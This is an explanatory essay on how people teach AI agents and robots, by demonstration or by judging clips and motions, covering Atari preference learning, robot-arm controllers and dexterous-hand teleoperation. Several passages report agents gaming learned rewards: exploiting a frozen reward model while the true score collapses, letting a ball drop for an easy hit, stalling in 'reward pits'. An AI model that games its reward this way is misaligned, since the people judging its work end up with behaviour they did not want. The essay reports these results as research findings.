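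In Pong, the tester lost by eight points on average and at best drew, so an agent that imitated the tester perfectly would be a losing player too. But even a weak player can see which of two clips shows the ball going past the opponent, and reinforcement learning can use those judgments to find moves that the player couldn't demonstrate. The resulting agents won by 19 points.

In Enduro, the tester averaged 641 and the trained agents scored at least 1,200. The recordings hurt performance in this game, as the agent trained without them reached 1,600. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the penalty for departing from the tester's commands, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

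The researchers call their agents superhuman in two games, Pong and Enduro. Both averages for Breakout also exceed the tester's best score, 79. But Breakout scores varied widely between runs, depending on whether an agent discovered that it could tunnel through the wall of blocks and bounce the ball behind it. The tester never did this in the recordings.

Ibarz and colleagues give three counts of the games in which their agent beat imitation, each based on a different threshold. In the abstract they report seven of nine, which they explain in the discussion as the games where about 1,000 comparisons were enough to win. In the results section they report eight, every game except Private Eye, and six in which the agent won in every condition, even with the fewest labels. With automatic labels, the agent also beat imitation in Private Eye, scoring 52,000 to 43,048.

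However, imitation was a weak baseline. The combined method nearly tripled imitation's score on Q\*bert but still earned less than a sixth of the tester's score, and less than a tenth on Montezuma's Revenge. The tester had played both games excellently, but the algorithms of 2018 could learn little from the demonstrations. These wins are therefore better evidence of the limits of those algorithms than of how much a demonstration can convey.

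In Seaquest, the player shoots enemies, rescues divers, and has to surface before the air runs out. The agents never learned to surface, partly because of how comparisons work. A comparison shows which clip is better but not by how much, so 10 points against 11 gives the same label as 10 against 100. The labels therefore did not show how much more the divers were worth than the shooting. The researchers had also removed the signal that a game was over, and the extra time for shooting outweighed the small penalty they put in its place. An agent trained on the same recordings and the real score reached 12,400 points.

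### When neither clip is better

To earn the first reward in Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump to a platform, climb down another ladder, get past an enemy and climb up to a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this sequence and reports that DQN, which explores by giving an occasional random command, scored zero after 200 million frames. If the sequence required one particular command out of 18 at only ten moments, a random player would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Several commands often have the same effect, so the real odds are better but still very poor.

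Comparisons cannot help until the agent does something worth preferring. A synthetic labeler marks two clips without points as a tie. If *P* is the predicted chance that the first clip wins, the penalty for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\ln P-\tfrac12\ln(1-P).$$

It is smallest, at 0.69, when *P* is one half, meaning both clips have the same total reward. Thousands of ties therefore train the reward model to give all clips the same reward, which leaves the agent no reason to go anywhere in particular. This explains why Ibarz and colleagues saw no progress from comparisons alone in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. More accurate judgments would not have helped, because the synthetic labeler's answers already matched the score exactly.

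The tester's recordings avoided the problem. An agent that starts by copying the tester reaches places where it can score, and its clips begin to differ. Just a fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, improved results significantly. In Q\*bert, an agent trained with demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons did better than one trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

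A human judge might do better than the synthetic one, because a person can see that one clip ends closer to the key even if neither earns points. People had given credit for this kind of progress in Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues did not try human comparisons without demonstrations, so their results don't show whether people could have guided an agent through Montezuma's Revenge by judging alone. They did try human judges together with demonstrations, with discouraging results.

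### Well-meant answers that trapped the agent

Human answers did better than the synthetic labels only in BeamRider. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about equally well in most of the other games. One might have expected them to do better in the exploration-heavy games, because people could encourage promising moves there.

The contractors had instructions to judge only the outcomes they could see, but Ibarz and colleagues found that the contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The agent got stuck in what the researchers call "reward pits", repeating the same fruitless behavior instead of exploring further. This may be because the reward model scores four frames at a time and has no record of where the agent has been. If people like clips of the agent walking toward a ladder, the model rewards that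 walk every time, and the agent may gain more by repeating it than by climbing into a room that nobody has rated.

People also penalized clips of Montezuma's Revenge in which the player died. The game's score has no such penalty, and an agent can avoid dying by doing very little, so it became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit. Each of these preferences makes sense within a 1.7-second clip and causes problems only when an agent pursues it for hours.

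Ordinary mistakes added to the problem, since between 5% and 10% of the human answers were wrong. When the researchers added errors at such rates to synthetic labels, performance fell only a little in most games but badly in Montezuma's Revenge. Most pairs of clips in that game are ties, so the reward model has few informative answers to outweigh a wrong one.

Narrow judgments did not always do harm. In Q\*bert, people's answers did not reflect whether the agent had changed one block or two within a clip. The reward model fitted to those answers still followed the score well over 1,000 steps, a little more than a minute of play. The clips were as short as in 2017, so clip length alone cannot explain the earlier failure on this game. The 2018 agents also had the tester's recordings and a different learning algorithm.

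### What happened when the labeling stopped

Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model could replace the judge. For each game, they took the reward model from their most successful run, froze it so that no new answers could change it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. No new agent did significantly better than one whose reward model kept changing, although a finished model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. As training went on, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed.

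The new agents reached situations that the frozen model had not been trained to judge, and they exploited its errors. The models also timed rewards imprecisely. If a model rewards the moments before a success as well as the success itself, an agent can collect reward by repeatedly stopping just short of succeeding.

A simpler version of this had appeared in 2017. When Christiano and colleagues gathered synthetic labels only at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies. Leike and colleagues explained that the agent had come to treat the rally as better than winning or losing the point.

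Continued labeling fixed the problem. Once the agent exploits an error often enough for the behavior to appear in the clips, a judge can prefer other clips, and the reward model then learns to give the exploit less reward the next time it is trained. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. While labeling continued, they sometimes saw the score fall as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but the drop was temporary.

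This is good evidence that a reward model needs a judge throughout training. It is weaker evidence that a person can be that judge, because in most of these runs the judge was a program that had access to the true score and so could not be fooled by an exploit. A person has to recognize the exploit. The repair also comes late, since the agent must misbehave regularly before anyone sees it, although this is harmless in a video game.

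### Exploration after 2018

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a method, Go-Explore, that later beat average human scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye without human demonstrations. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations an agent has reached. It picks a promising one, restores the game to that point and tries random commands from there. The best sequences it finds then serve as demonstrations for training a policy. The policies averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 95,756 in Private Eye, both above the expert tester's averages. When the researchers specified which features mattered, such as rooms and keys, the average in Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1.7 million, higher than the human world record of 1.2 million.

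Go-Explore relied on the game's score, so it solved the problem of finding good behavior but not the problem of judging it. It also showed that the tester's recordings had been making up for poor exploration, which better software could fix.

Other researchers used demonstrations without limiting the agent to the player's skill. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) started the agent's practice from points along one recording and trained it on the score, so it could depart from what the player had done. The agent beat all previously published scores on the game. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) combined showing with judging. Its method, T-REX, fitted a reward to 12 human recordings per game, ranked from worst to best by their true scores. The agent beat the best of the recordings in Q\*bert,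 Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but failed to learn Montezuma's Revenge.

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) addressed reward pits most directly. People saw two situations that a simulated robot had reached and chose the one closer to the goal. A network learned from these answers to estimate how far a situation was from the goal, and the robot returned more often to situations that seemed close and explored at random from there. The policy learned from hindsight. Whatever situation the robot had reached was treated as if it had been the goal, so the recorded commands became a correct example of how to get there. Because the answers never served as the reward, a wrong one wasted exploration time but did not change what counted as success.

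In one test, a simulated robot learned a kitchen task from 2,678 answers given by 109 annotators from 13 countries, and the human answers worked better than synthetic ones. With synthetic labels, the method also beat learning a reward from comparisons on a set of simulated tasks. The method requires a goal that amounts to reaching a particular situation, such as getting a key, so it does not suit a task like performing a graceful backflip.

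Later methods continued to use human judgments to direct exploration. *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2024) calls learning from preferences inefficient when rewards are rare and distant. Without fitting a reward model, its method pulls the policy toward behavior people preferred. *SENIOR* (2025) encourages the agent to visit the kinds of situations people favored and selects pairs of clips that are easy to tell apart. *CueLearner* (2025) trains a network on a small number of human corrections and uses it to adjust the agent's actions in new situations.

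The same difficulty arises in training language models, where people can compare only the responses that a model produces. Li and Yan proved in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) that some existing exploration methods can keep collecting uninformative comparisons for an extremely long time. They proposed choosing the comparisons that matter most for improving the policy. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) continues this line of work.

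*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) again used human judges for Atari games. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game, or 750 in all. They compared clips of previously recorded play, and the method chose the pairs whose comparison would reveal most about the best policy. The resulting agent scored about 13,500 on Q\*bert, while the best of four rival methods scored about 8,300. People can evidently judge Q\*bert well enough to teach an agent to play it with far fewer answers than in 2017, at least when the agent does not have to find the good moves itself.

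## Robot arms with more joints than the controller can command

A joystick can give every command that an Atari game accepts, but far fewer than a robot arm with seven joints accepts. Since at least 2013, researchers have cited this mismatch as a reason to ask people for judgments instead of demonstrations. The size of the mismatch depends on the controller and the task, and controllers have improved a great deal since 2013.

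### Seven joints and a stick with two axes

It takes three numbers to specify the position of a robot's hand and three more to specify its orientation, so an arm needs six joints to place its hand freely. A seventh joint is spare. Human arms have the same surplus, which is why you can raise and lower your elbow while keeping your palm flat on a table. A seven-jointed arm can usually hold its hand in one place in infinitely many postures, some of which are contorted or leave a joint at its limit. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, point out that a demonstrator has to supply a posture for the whole arm at every time step, and that the postures have to fit together into one motion.

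Most controllers spare the operator this choice. The operator steers the hand, and software works out the joint angles. That leaves six movements of the hand plus the opening and closing of the gripper, which is still too many for one stick. The usual solution is to split them into modes. *LAMS* (2025) describes a common arrangement:

| Mode | Pushing the stick forward or back | Pushing the stick left or right |
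|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves the hand forward or back | moves the hand left or right |
| 2 | moves the hand up or down | rolls the hand |
| 3 | pitches the hand up or down | turns the hand left or right |
| 4 | opens or closes the gripper | does nothing |

A button cycles through the four modes in order, so going from mode 1 to mode 2 takes one press, but going back takes three. To move a cup forward and upward, the operator has to alternate between these two modes, so the cup rises in steps rather than along a slope.

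This matters most to people with wheelchair-mounted arms, who steer them every day. *In Time and Space* (2023) cites earlier research in which tasks took markedly longer when people chose when to switch modes than when the switches were optimally timed. The paper also tests software that remaps the two axes as the hand approaches an object. In a virtual-reality test with a seven-jointed arm, people switched modes less often but finished no sooner, and they found the changing controls hard to follow. *Point and Go* (2025) had more success with a simpler idea. The user sweeps the gripper around until it points in the desired direction, then drives it along that line. In a study with three tasks, this cut completion times by 31% and mode switches by 33%.

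### Correcting a motion instead of performing it

Jain and colleagues proposed that people improve the robot's motions instead of demonstrating their own, and compared this to using a search engine. Few people could list the best web pages for a query, but anyone can click on a result that looks better than the top one. Likewise, someone who couldn't smoothly steer an arm carrying a glass of water past a laptop can see that one proposed path is safer than another.

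They developed the idea further in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016). The robot's planning software generates several possible motions and ranks them by a score. The user can then respond in three ways:

- Re-ranking. The user watches simulated motions in order on a touch screen and taps the first one that is better than the robot's top choice.
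- Moving the arm. The robot's motors cancel out the weight of the arm, and the user pushes it by hand to correct one point along the path. The 2013 work had only this method and re-ranking.
- Moving a marker. The user corrects a point in a simulator on screen, for robots whose arms people cannot move freely by hand.

Each correction gives the computer a better motion to compare with the one it proposed. The computer scores a motion with a weighted sum of measured features, such as how far an object tilts or how close it passes to a person. After each correction, it adds the features of the better motion to the weights and subtracts those of the proposed one.

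Suppose there are only two features, height above the table and distance from the nearest person, and both weights start at zero. The robot proposes to carry a carton of eggs at a height of 0.5 meters, 0.2 meters from a person. The user prefers a path at a height of 0.1 meters, 0.3 meters from the person. The weight for height becomes 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the weight for distance becomes 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The proposed path now scores −0.18 and the preferred path −0.01, so the robot would choose the preferred path next time. It would also tend to carry other fragile things low, if the features include fragility.

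The user never has to supply the best motion. Jain and colleagues proved that after *T* corrections, the average gap between the robot's choices and the best ones, measured by the user's own hidden score, is at most

$$\frac{2C\lVert w^*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t .$$

Here α is the share of the remaining gap that a correction is supposed to close, and ξ<sub>t</sub> is the amount by which correction *t* misses that target. The user's true weights are *w*\*, and *C* limits the size of the features. If corrections close a tenth of the gap instead of all of it, the limit is ten times as high. But four times as many corrections still halve the first term, as they would if the user supplied perfect motions. More corrections do not remove the error in the second term if the user is wrong in the same way every time.

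The researchers tested the method on 16 grocery checkout tasks with a Baxter robot and 35 household tasks with a PR2. Both robots have two seven-jointed arms. Experts had rated 3,400 motions from 1 to 5, and the researchers scored the method by dividing the rating of the robot's top choice by the best rating available. Over 20 rounds of feedback, the score averaged 0.89 for grocery tasks and 0.85 for household tasks. Planning software with hand-written preferences, such as keeping a glass upright, scored 0.57 and 0.44. Some preferences, such as not carrying heavy things over fragile ones, were hard to write down.

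Five undergraduates not involved in the research then trained Baxter on ten tasks each until they were satisfied with the robot's first choice. Each task took about three re-rankings and two corrections by hand, and 5.5 minutes on average. The students rated the motions they had taught at 3.8 out of 5.

The study shows that people can teach an arm this way, but not that demonstrating would have been harder, because nobody in it demonstrated a whole motion. As the tasks became harder, people moved the arm by hand more often, since that let them fix a bad point exactly. Re-ranking cannot help when all the proposals are bad and already in the right order, much as the Atari agents could learn nothing from a comparison when neither clip scored. Correcting a point by hand is a small demonstration, so these users relied more on demonstrating and less on judging when the tasks were difficult, which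 complicates the argument.

### Choosing questions for a person to answer

Re-ranking depends on which motions the planner proposes. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) instead had the computer construct pairs of motions for people to compare. They said people find it hard to demonstrate the motion of a many-jointed arm or an aggressive driving maneuver. Their experiments were about driving, so the results support the method but not the claim about arms.

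The computer keeps track of every set of weights that might describe what the person wants. Each answer makes some of these sets less likely. The computer looks for a pair of motions where either answer would rule out as much as possible. If people never made mistakes, and the person would choose motion A under 80% of the remaining sets, choosing A would rule out only 20% of them. A pair that splits the sets in half would rule out 50% whichever motion the person picked. In the driving tests, the computer found the right weights faster with questions chosen this way than with questions chosen without regard to earlier answers.

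### One demonstration and fifteen comparisons

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) ran a more direct test on an arm in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. Their method, DemPref, starts with a demonstration and then uses comparison questions of the kind Sadigh and colleagues had developed. They reasoned that a demonstration contains more information, while a comparison is more accurate.

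The demonstration gives the computer a rough idea of the weights. For a demonstration with total features Φ, the method multiplies the probability of each set of weights *w* by a factor proportional to

$$e^{\beta\, w\cdot\Phi},$$

where β expresses how far to trust the demonstrator. Weights under which the demonstration would score well become more probable. The comparisons then settle the details.

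Fifteen people, six of them with experience in robotics, tried DemPref on a Fetch, a mobile robot with a seven-jointed arm. The task was to bring the robot's hand as close as possible to a target while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. To demonstrate, people steered the hand with a keyboard, so software chose the arm's posture. Each person trained the robot in two ways, in varying order. They gave five demonstrations for inverse reinforcement learning, and one demonstration plus answers to 15 comparison questions for DemPref. The robot trained in a simulator with each learned reward and then performed the task three times for the person, with the block or target in a new place.

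People thought the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.0201 for both). If people had no real preference, a result this lopsided would occur about 2% of the time. Many had struggled with the keyboard. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about the study shows an attempt by a user with long experience of controlling robots. The motion is choppy, and the hand doesn't quite reach the target.

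Judging took less skill than steering, but people did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). The computer needed about 45 seconds to work out each question, so a person spent more than 11 minutes waiting for the 15 questions. One participant said the system with five demonstrations had taken less time overall. Another found it hard to tell what the comparisons were about.

Besides being poorly steered, the other robot had learned a flawed reward, and in many cases it did not even reach for the target. Palan and colleagues found that inverse reinforcement learning had often given too much weight to avoiding the block. This did no harm in the training layout, but in one test layout the block stood closer to the robot, and the learned penalty for passing near it outweighed the reward for reaching the target. The reward had overfit to the one layout in which people had demonstrated,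 which could have happened with a skilled operator too. Palan and colleagues expected more varied layouts and better-chosen features to help.

The study therefore can't separate the difficulty of steering from the difficulty of inferring a reward from five examples. It also had no group that used comparisons alone. DemPref's success is stronger evidence for adding comparisons to a demonstration, as in the Atari experiments, than for replacing demonstrations with comparisons.

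Palan and colleagues also ran simulations to see how much one demonstration helps. For the arm, the computer came as close to the true weights with one demonstration and ten comparisons as it did with 20 comparisons alone. Without a demonstration, matching that combination took 30 comparisons for a driving task and 35 for landing a spacecraft. Three demonstrations worked less well than one on the simulated arm, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations there. An optimizer that knew the true reward produced these demonstrations, so the results don't show how well people can steer an arm.

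The complaint about tricky questions had a mathematical cause. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) showed in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that the rule for choosing questions rates a pair of identical motions as an ideal question. Every set of weights predicts a 50% chance of either answer, so by the rule's calculation each answer would eliminate half the possibilities. But the person can only guess, so the computer learns nothing. Pairs that are nearly identical are almost as bad. The paper's example is a question about whether someone would rather their car merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

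Their replacement rule favors questions whose answers are hard for the computer to predict but clear to the person. Twelve people answered 15 questions from each rule about the physical Fetch robot, mixed together and unlabeled. They found the replacement rule's questions significantly easier. How well people can judge a motion therefore depends partly on what the computer shows them.

### When people do not want the robot to copy them

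Even a person with perfect control may demonstrate the wrong thing. Palan and colleagues cite *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), in which fifteen students drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The students returned on a later day as passengers in simulated self-driving cars, which drove in four styles: aggressively, defensively, like another participant, and like the student. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out the jitter so the students would not recognize their own driving.

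On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.0121), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style in at least one of the four test situations. In each situation, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify which style actually was closest. One student complained that a car left more room than the student would have, although the car was replaying that student's own driving.

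The students had full control of the car and showed accurately how they drove, but they wanted a car to drive them differently, so a better steering wheel would not solve this problem. Comparisons avoid the mismatch because people respond to the robot's behavior from the position they will actually be in. The evidence is modest, though. The difference was significant in only two of the four situations, and the students could choose only among the styles on offer. The simulator also did not move, and passengers who feel a real car brake might choose differently.

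### Guiding the arm by hand

The keyboard in the DemPref study was a weak form of demonstration, and better ones existed. Kinesthetic teaching, or guiding the arm by hand, requires no switching between control modes and lets the operator set the elbow as well as the hand. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a gamepad and with sensor-tracked hand gestures. Eight people, most of them new to guiding a robot by hand, demonstrated three tasks on a Franka Panda, another seven-jointed arm. The robot replayed each recording at least three times, except for a few that were unsafe to repeat.

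| | Put a peg in a bowl | Touch a point with a probe | Wrap a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, guiding by hand | 88.0% | 83.0% | 58.1% |
| Success, gamepad | 99.2% | 80.3% | 53.1% |
| Success, gestures | 92.7% | 72.2% | 48.8% |
| Time, guiding by hand | 17.4 s | 19.5 s | 24.0 s |
| Time, gamepad | 26.1 s | 39.2 s | 65.3 s |
| Time, gestures | 38.2 s | 41.6 s | 74.8 s |

The gamepad did best with the peg, where the robot's hand mostly comes straight down and hardly has to turn. So people can use a gamepad to demonstrate a simple task on a seven-jointed arm, almost without failure. The extra joints cause difficulty when the robot's hand has to move and turn together, as in wrapping a cable, which took 2.7 times as long with the gamepad as with guiding the arm by hand. Every participant found guiding by hand easiest, but barely more than half of the cable recordings made this way worked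 when replayed, so an easy method doesn't guarantee a good demonstration.

The 5.5 minutes per task in Jain and colleagues' study is long compared with these times, although the tasks were different. A beginner who can move a robot's arm by hand may finish a demonstration in 20 seconds. But the corrections in Jain and colleagues' study taught a score that the robot could apply to new objects and surroundings, whereas Vanc and colleagues tested only whether the robot could repeat what people had recorded.

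Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, went further and trained policies on the recordings. One person demonstrated each of three tasks 100 times with each of three methods: guiding a Panda by hand, holding a virtual-reality controller, and using a spacemouse, a knob that controls all six movements of the robot's hand at once. Policies trained on the hand-guided recordings did best at opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but worse at pressing the pump of a hand sanitizer bottle.

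Guiding the arm by hand can miss information the robot needs to press the pump. A robot presses on an object by aiming its hand at a point beyond the object's surface, and its motors push because the hand cannot get there. When a person moves the arm, the computer records only where the hand was, so a replay that aims for that recorded position may push too weakly. Li and colleagues had to replay these demonstrations a second time with a correction added, which made the motion jerky and doubled the replay time.

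Twelve students also tried all three methods. Hand guiding took less practice and was less frustrating than the other two, but it was the most tiring. When Li and colleagues asked which method they would use to collect data on a large scale, most students chose a remote control. With hand guiding, a person has to move the arm through every recording, and the robot then has to repeat the motion so that the cameras can film it without the person in the way.

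Mixing hand-guided recordings with ones made using the virtual-reality controller can save some of this effort. On the glass, a policy trained on 100 recordings of both kinds succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 70% for a policy trained on 100 hand-guided recordings. Each policy had 20 trials, so they differed by only one success. The comparison mainly shows that less physical work can give a similar result.

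### Leader arms and large collections

A leader arm, like the one that controlled the toilet-cleaning robot, has the advantages of both approaches. Because it has the same joints as the robot, the operator chooses the posture directly and does not have to switch modes. Li and colleagues note that the computer can record the commands from the leader, which makes a replay unnecessary. This also deals with the problem of the pump, because when the robot's hand stops at the surface, the operator can push the leader a little further, and the computer records that further position as the command.

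The main expense is a matching second arm for every robot arm. Many laboratories use cheaper devices that control only the movement of the robot's hand, while software sets the arm's posture. According to Li and colleagues, who cite Open X-Embodiment, a dataset pooled from many research groups, most large collections of robot demonstrations come from virtual-reality controllers and spacemice. These collections weaken the claim that people cannot demonstrate tasks on arms with many joints. The remaining difficulty is mostly the operator time, equipment, and failed recordings involved. Grippers reduce this burden because they add only one command, to open or close, whereas a hand with separate fingers can add a dozen or more.

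### Robots that outperform their recordings

Even with better controllers, people's recorded demonstrations contain hesitations and mistakes that a policy trained on them will copy. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported a way to improve on such demonstrations with π\*0.6, a model that controls robot arms using camera images and written instructions.

Training begins with demonstrations. The robot then practices tasks such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso, and an operator can take over when it goes wrong. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. From these marks, a second network learns to predict how much longer the robot will need to complete the task successfully. An action gets a good label if it brings success closer than the network predicted, and a bad one otherwise. The policy learns from all the actions and their labels,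 and when the robot is in use, the computer prompts the policy only for good actions.

On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and cut the failure rate roughly in half, compared with versions of the model that had not practiced in this way. This shows that training can improve on what a policy learns from its recordings. It does not show that the robot became faster than people steering it, because the comparison did not include human operators.

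People only had to judge whether the shirt was folded or the coffee made, which is easier than comparing two ways of moving an arm. They didn't have to judge speed, which was measured by counting time steps. These simple judgments were enough because demonstrations had already taught the robot to succeed on some attempts, as the game tester's recordings had done for the agent in Montezuma's Revenge.

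## Robot hands with a dozen or more moving joints

According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of the field, manufacturers advertise robot hands with between 6 and 42 degrees of freedom, and the leading models are converging on about 20 to 22. Manufacturers count degrees of freedom differently. One widely used hand has 12 joints but takes only six independent commands, because mechanical linkages move the others.

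When demonstrating with a robot hand, operators have often failed at tasks they could do in seconds with their own fingers, even though the robot hand has the same parts as their own.

### Why fingers are harder to steer than an arm

To control a robot hand, an operator usually moves their own hand while a glove or camera tracks the fingers. Software then retargets the pose by searching for the robot joint angles *q* that best reproduce its shape. In simplified form, it minimizes

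$$\sum_i \lVert k\,h_i-f_i(q)\rVert^2 .$$

Each *h<sub>i</sub>* is an arrow between two points on the operator's hand, such as from the wrist to the tip of the index finger. The matching arrow on the robot's hand is *f<sub>i</sub>*(*q*), and *k* corrects for the difference in hand size. If the robot's hand is 20% larger, *k* is 1.2, and a fingertip 150 millimeters from the operator's wrist becomes a target 180 millimeters from the robot's wrist.

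The robot's joints sit in different places from a person's, so usually no set of angles matches every arrow. The remaining error hardly matters while the hand is empty, but once the fingers hold an object, an error of a few millimeters can cause them to drop or crush it. Human fingertips are also soft and smooth, while robot fingertips often have rough edges. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *DexterityGen* that the way an object moved in their early experiments was very sensitive to fingertip shape.

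The formula also leaves out force. To press harder, the operator has to close their own hand further, just as they would push a leader arm further. But they usually can't feel the object, and the robot's fingers often hide the point of contact. Some devices vibrate on contact, which helps a little. Pei describes a study with nine participants in which vibration at each finger raised the success rate by 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on the task.

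Delay makes brief touches difficult, because the operator sees the robot make contact only after they should have let go. The operator also has to position the whole hand while shaping the fingers. An error at the wrist moves every fingertip, and turning the wrist can hide some of the operator's fingers from the camera that tracks them.

### Three ways to steer the same robot

A study from July 2026 shows how much the choice of interface matters. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DexDirect*, mounted a hand with 16 joints and 13 motors on a six-jointed arm. Ten people, none of whom had used any of the interfaces before, steered it in three ways:

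- AnyTeleop. A camera tracks the operator's arm and hand as they move through the air, and the robot follows.
- TeleDex. The operator moves a smartphone that tracks its own position, and the robot's hand follows the phone.
- DexDirect. The operator's left hand drags the arm by a handle at the robot's wrist, while the motors cancel out the arm's weight. A webcam tracks the fingers of the operator's right hand.

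The researchers kept the robot, finger-retargeting software, visual feedback and tasks the same, and varied only how people positioned the robot's hand. Participants practiced each task for one minute with each interface, then had two minutes to complete it as many times as they could, or three minutes if the task was removing a block from a Jenga tower.

| Task | DexDirect | TeleDex | AnyTeleop |
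|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a Jenga block | 94%, 10.5 s | 69%, 49.8 s | 44%, 35.5 s |
| Unplug a USB connector | 95%, 5.9 s | 81%, 10.4 s | 39%, 17.8 s |
| Rotate a turntable, then move a cube | 96%, 8.4 s | 85%, 22.0 s | 50%, 47.1 s |
| Erase a word from a whiteboard | 91%, 13.9 s | 56%, 39.1 s | 0% |
| Type "bot" on a keyboard | 71%, 6.6 s | 32%, 17.5 s | 0% |

The percentages are average success rates, and the times are averages for successful attempts. People completed 481 successful demonstrations with DexDirect, 151 with TeleDex and 28 with AnyTeleop. The ten participants used each interface for a combined 110 timed minutes, so they completed about 262, 82 and 15 successful demonstrations an hour, respectively.

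Videos of the AnyTeleop attempts showed why people never managed to erase the word or to type. At the whiteboard, they couldn't control how far the eraser was from the surface, so it pressed too lightly or lost contact. At the keyboard, the robot responded so late that people often held a key too long and typed the same letter several times.

The people who used AnyTeleop typed successfully with the same fingers when they could hold the arm. If the researchers had tested only AnyTeleop, they might have concluded that people can't demonstrate typing with this robot. A claim that people cannot demonstrate a task should therefore name the equipment they used, since the obstacle may be the interface rather than the task.

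Kim and colleagues built the winning interface and reproduced AnyTeleop's arm control themselves. One minute of practice also favors an interface that people understand immediately, and longer training might have narrowed the gap. These are reasons to be cautious about the exact ratios, but they matter less to the claim that such demonstrations are impossible, because even a few successes would refute it.

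It is unclear from the study which advantage of DexDirect mattered most. Holding the arm removes the delay, lets people feel resistance through the handle, and means they don't have to translate their own movements into the robot's. Participants rated it as less work overall, averaging 2.01 on a workload questionnaire, compared with 3.08 for TeleDex and 3.81 for AnyTeleop. However, they found it more physically tiring. The operator also needs both hands to control one robot hand and has to stand beside the robot.

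One operator recorded 200 demonstrations of moving a cube onto a box, and a policy trained on them succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. But none of the study's tasks required turning an object within the hand, which is much harder.

### Feeling the object while demonstrating

With DexDirect, the operator feels some resistance through the handle but nothing at the fingertips. *KineDex* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) straps the operator's fingers to the backs of the robot's, so the operator can move them and feel what they touch. The robot's thumb is positioned too differently from a person's to be strapped this way, so the operator moves it with their other hand.

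The researchers compared this with teleoperation through a virtual-reality headset, using the same model of robot hand for both. The hand has 12 joints, but only six move independently. They counted successes in 20 attempts at each task.

| Task | Guiding the fingers directly | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a bottle | 20 | 19 |
| Pick up a paper cup | 20 | 9 |
| Unscrew a cap | 20 | 7 |
| Plug in a charger | 18 | 0 |
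| Press a syringe | 20 | 4 |

People using the headset often crushed the paper cup because they couldn't feel how hard they were squeezing. They never managed to plug in the charger, but guiding the robot's fingers directly worked 18 times.

Direct guidance was also faster, but later papers disagree about how much. In *KineDex*, demonstrating the syringe task took roughly half as long as with the headset, and the bottle task took less than a third as long. Pei correctly summarizes this as more than twice as fast on two tasks. *DexTac* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits *KineDex* with a 4.7-fold reduction in time and an increase in success from 46.7% to 96.7%. *KineDex* states neither figure. The percentages match its combined results for the bottle, cup and charger, which leave out two tasks where the headset did poorly. Across all five tasks, success rose from 39% to 98%. The 4.7-fold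 figure may come from another version of the paper, but the times in *KineDex* do not support it.

The operator's body also gets in the way of the cameras, as it does when people guide an arm by hand. The researchers used software to erase the person from each frame and fill in the background, instead of having the robot replay each motion. Policies trained without this step failed in all 180 trials across nine tasks, including the five in the table.

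They also had to give the policy a way to use the forces recorded by the fingertip sensors. As with the hand sanitizer pump, copying the recorded positions alone makes the robot touch an object without pressing on it. The policy therefore predicts a force *f* for each finger, and the controller sets the joint's target to

$$x_{\text{target}}=x+Kf,$$

where *x* is the joint's current position and *K* is a constant. If *K* is 2 degrees per newton, a predicted force of 3 newtons places the target 6 degrees beyond the current position. Policies with this correction succeeded in 134 of 180 trials, compared with 30 without it.

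People can also demonstrate a task without a robot. In *DexViTac* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), people wore gloves with touch sensors while using a pipette, erasing a whiteboard, inserting a marker and picking up fruit. The average demonstration took 13.1 seconds with a bare hand, 14.5 seconds with the gloves and 112.3 seconds by teleoperating the robot, more than eight times as long as with a bare hand.

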